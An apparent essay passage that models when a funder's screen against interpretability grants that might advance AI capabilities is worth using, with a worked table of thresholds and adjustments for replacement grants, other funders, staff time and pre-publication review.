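Suppose 10 of every 100 proposals that a funder would otherwise support are harmful, and a screen would catch 60% of those but wrongly reject 15% of the other 90. The screen would stop 6 harmful grants and lose 13.5 useful ones. It is therefore worth using only if a harmful grant does more than 2.25 times (13.5 ÷ 6) as much harm as a useful grant does good.

In general, if a fraction p of proposals is harmful, and the screen catches a fraction t of those and wrongly rejects a fraction f of the rest, it pays when

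D/U > f(1 − p) / (tp).

| Assumptions | Harmful grants stopped | Useful grants lost | Pays if D/U is over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% harmful, 60% caught, 15% wrongly rejected | 6 | 13.5 | 2.25 |
| Only 5% wrongly rejected | 6 | 4.5 | 0.75 |
| 80% caught, but 40% wrongly rejected | 8 | 36 | 4.5 |
| Only 1% harmful | 0.6 | 14.85 | 24.75 |
| 30% harmful | 18 | 10.5 | 0.58 |

The third row shows what a funder might get from a rule against anything that "may help architects". This rule catches more harmful grants than the first screen, but it is a worse choice unless the harm is large. Harmful grants may also be as rare as in the fourth row. A commenter on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* pointed out that few capability advances last, but that a single one inspired by interpretability could have a very large effect. A screen for such rare cases would be worth using only if the funder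 expected the harm from the worst grant to exceed the benefit of about 25 good ones.

These figures assume that the money from a rejected proposal produces no value. A funder that is short of money and has good applicants waiting can fund the next one instead. Suppose each replacement is harmless and worth 80% of a useful grant. The 19.5 replacements are then worth 15.6U, which exceeds the 13.5U the funder lost, so the screen is a net gain even before counting the harm it prevents. The Long-Term Future Fund was in roughly this position in 2023. A funder with plenty of money and too few good projects has to use the stricter figure of 2.25.

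The threshold also depends on which rejected projects other funders support. If they fund half of the harmful projects and half of the useful ones, the screen's benefit and damage both halve, so the threshold stays the same. But harmful projects may be easier to fund elsewhere, because companies like them. If two-thirds of the harmful projects and one-third of the useful ones find other money, the screen stops only 2 harmful projects and 9 useful ones, which doubles the threshold to 4.5.

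A screen would also take staff time, whatever its result. Spending two extra hours on each of 100 proposals would take 200 hours, and two hours is nearly as much time as the Long-Term Future Fund could spend on each application in 2023. A funder could save most of that time by asking every applicant question 10 from the checklist and closely reading only the proposals that concern training, architecture or a finished model's performance.

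A funder can also lose less when its screen flags useful projects by mistake. Suppose it funds all 100 proposals but requires review before publication for the 19.5 that its screen flags. If the review prevents half the harm from the 6 harmful projects, and the delay reduces the value of the 13.5 useful ones by a tenth, the funder prevents 3D of harm and loses 1.35U of value. The screen is then worthwhile whenever D/U is over 0.45, compared with 2.25 if the funder refuses flagged proposals outright. The review would have to be quick and the reviewers good at recognising danger, but it could be worthwhile even if a harmful grant does less harm than a useful one does good.

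Funders don't seem to have published estimates of p, t or f. They could estimate how often a screen would reject proposals by having reviewers apply it to a few hundred old proposals without knowing how they turned out. If the reviewers rejected 40% of the grants that now look useful, the funder would know, before turning anyone away, that the screen was too strict. Estimating how many harmful proposals it catches would be much harder, because so few cases like H3 are known.
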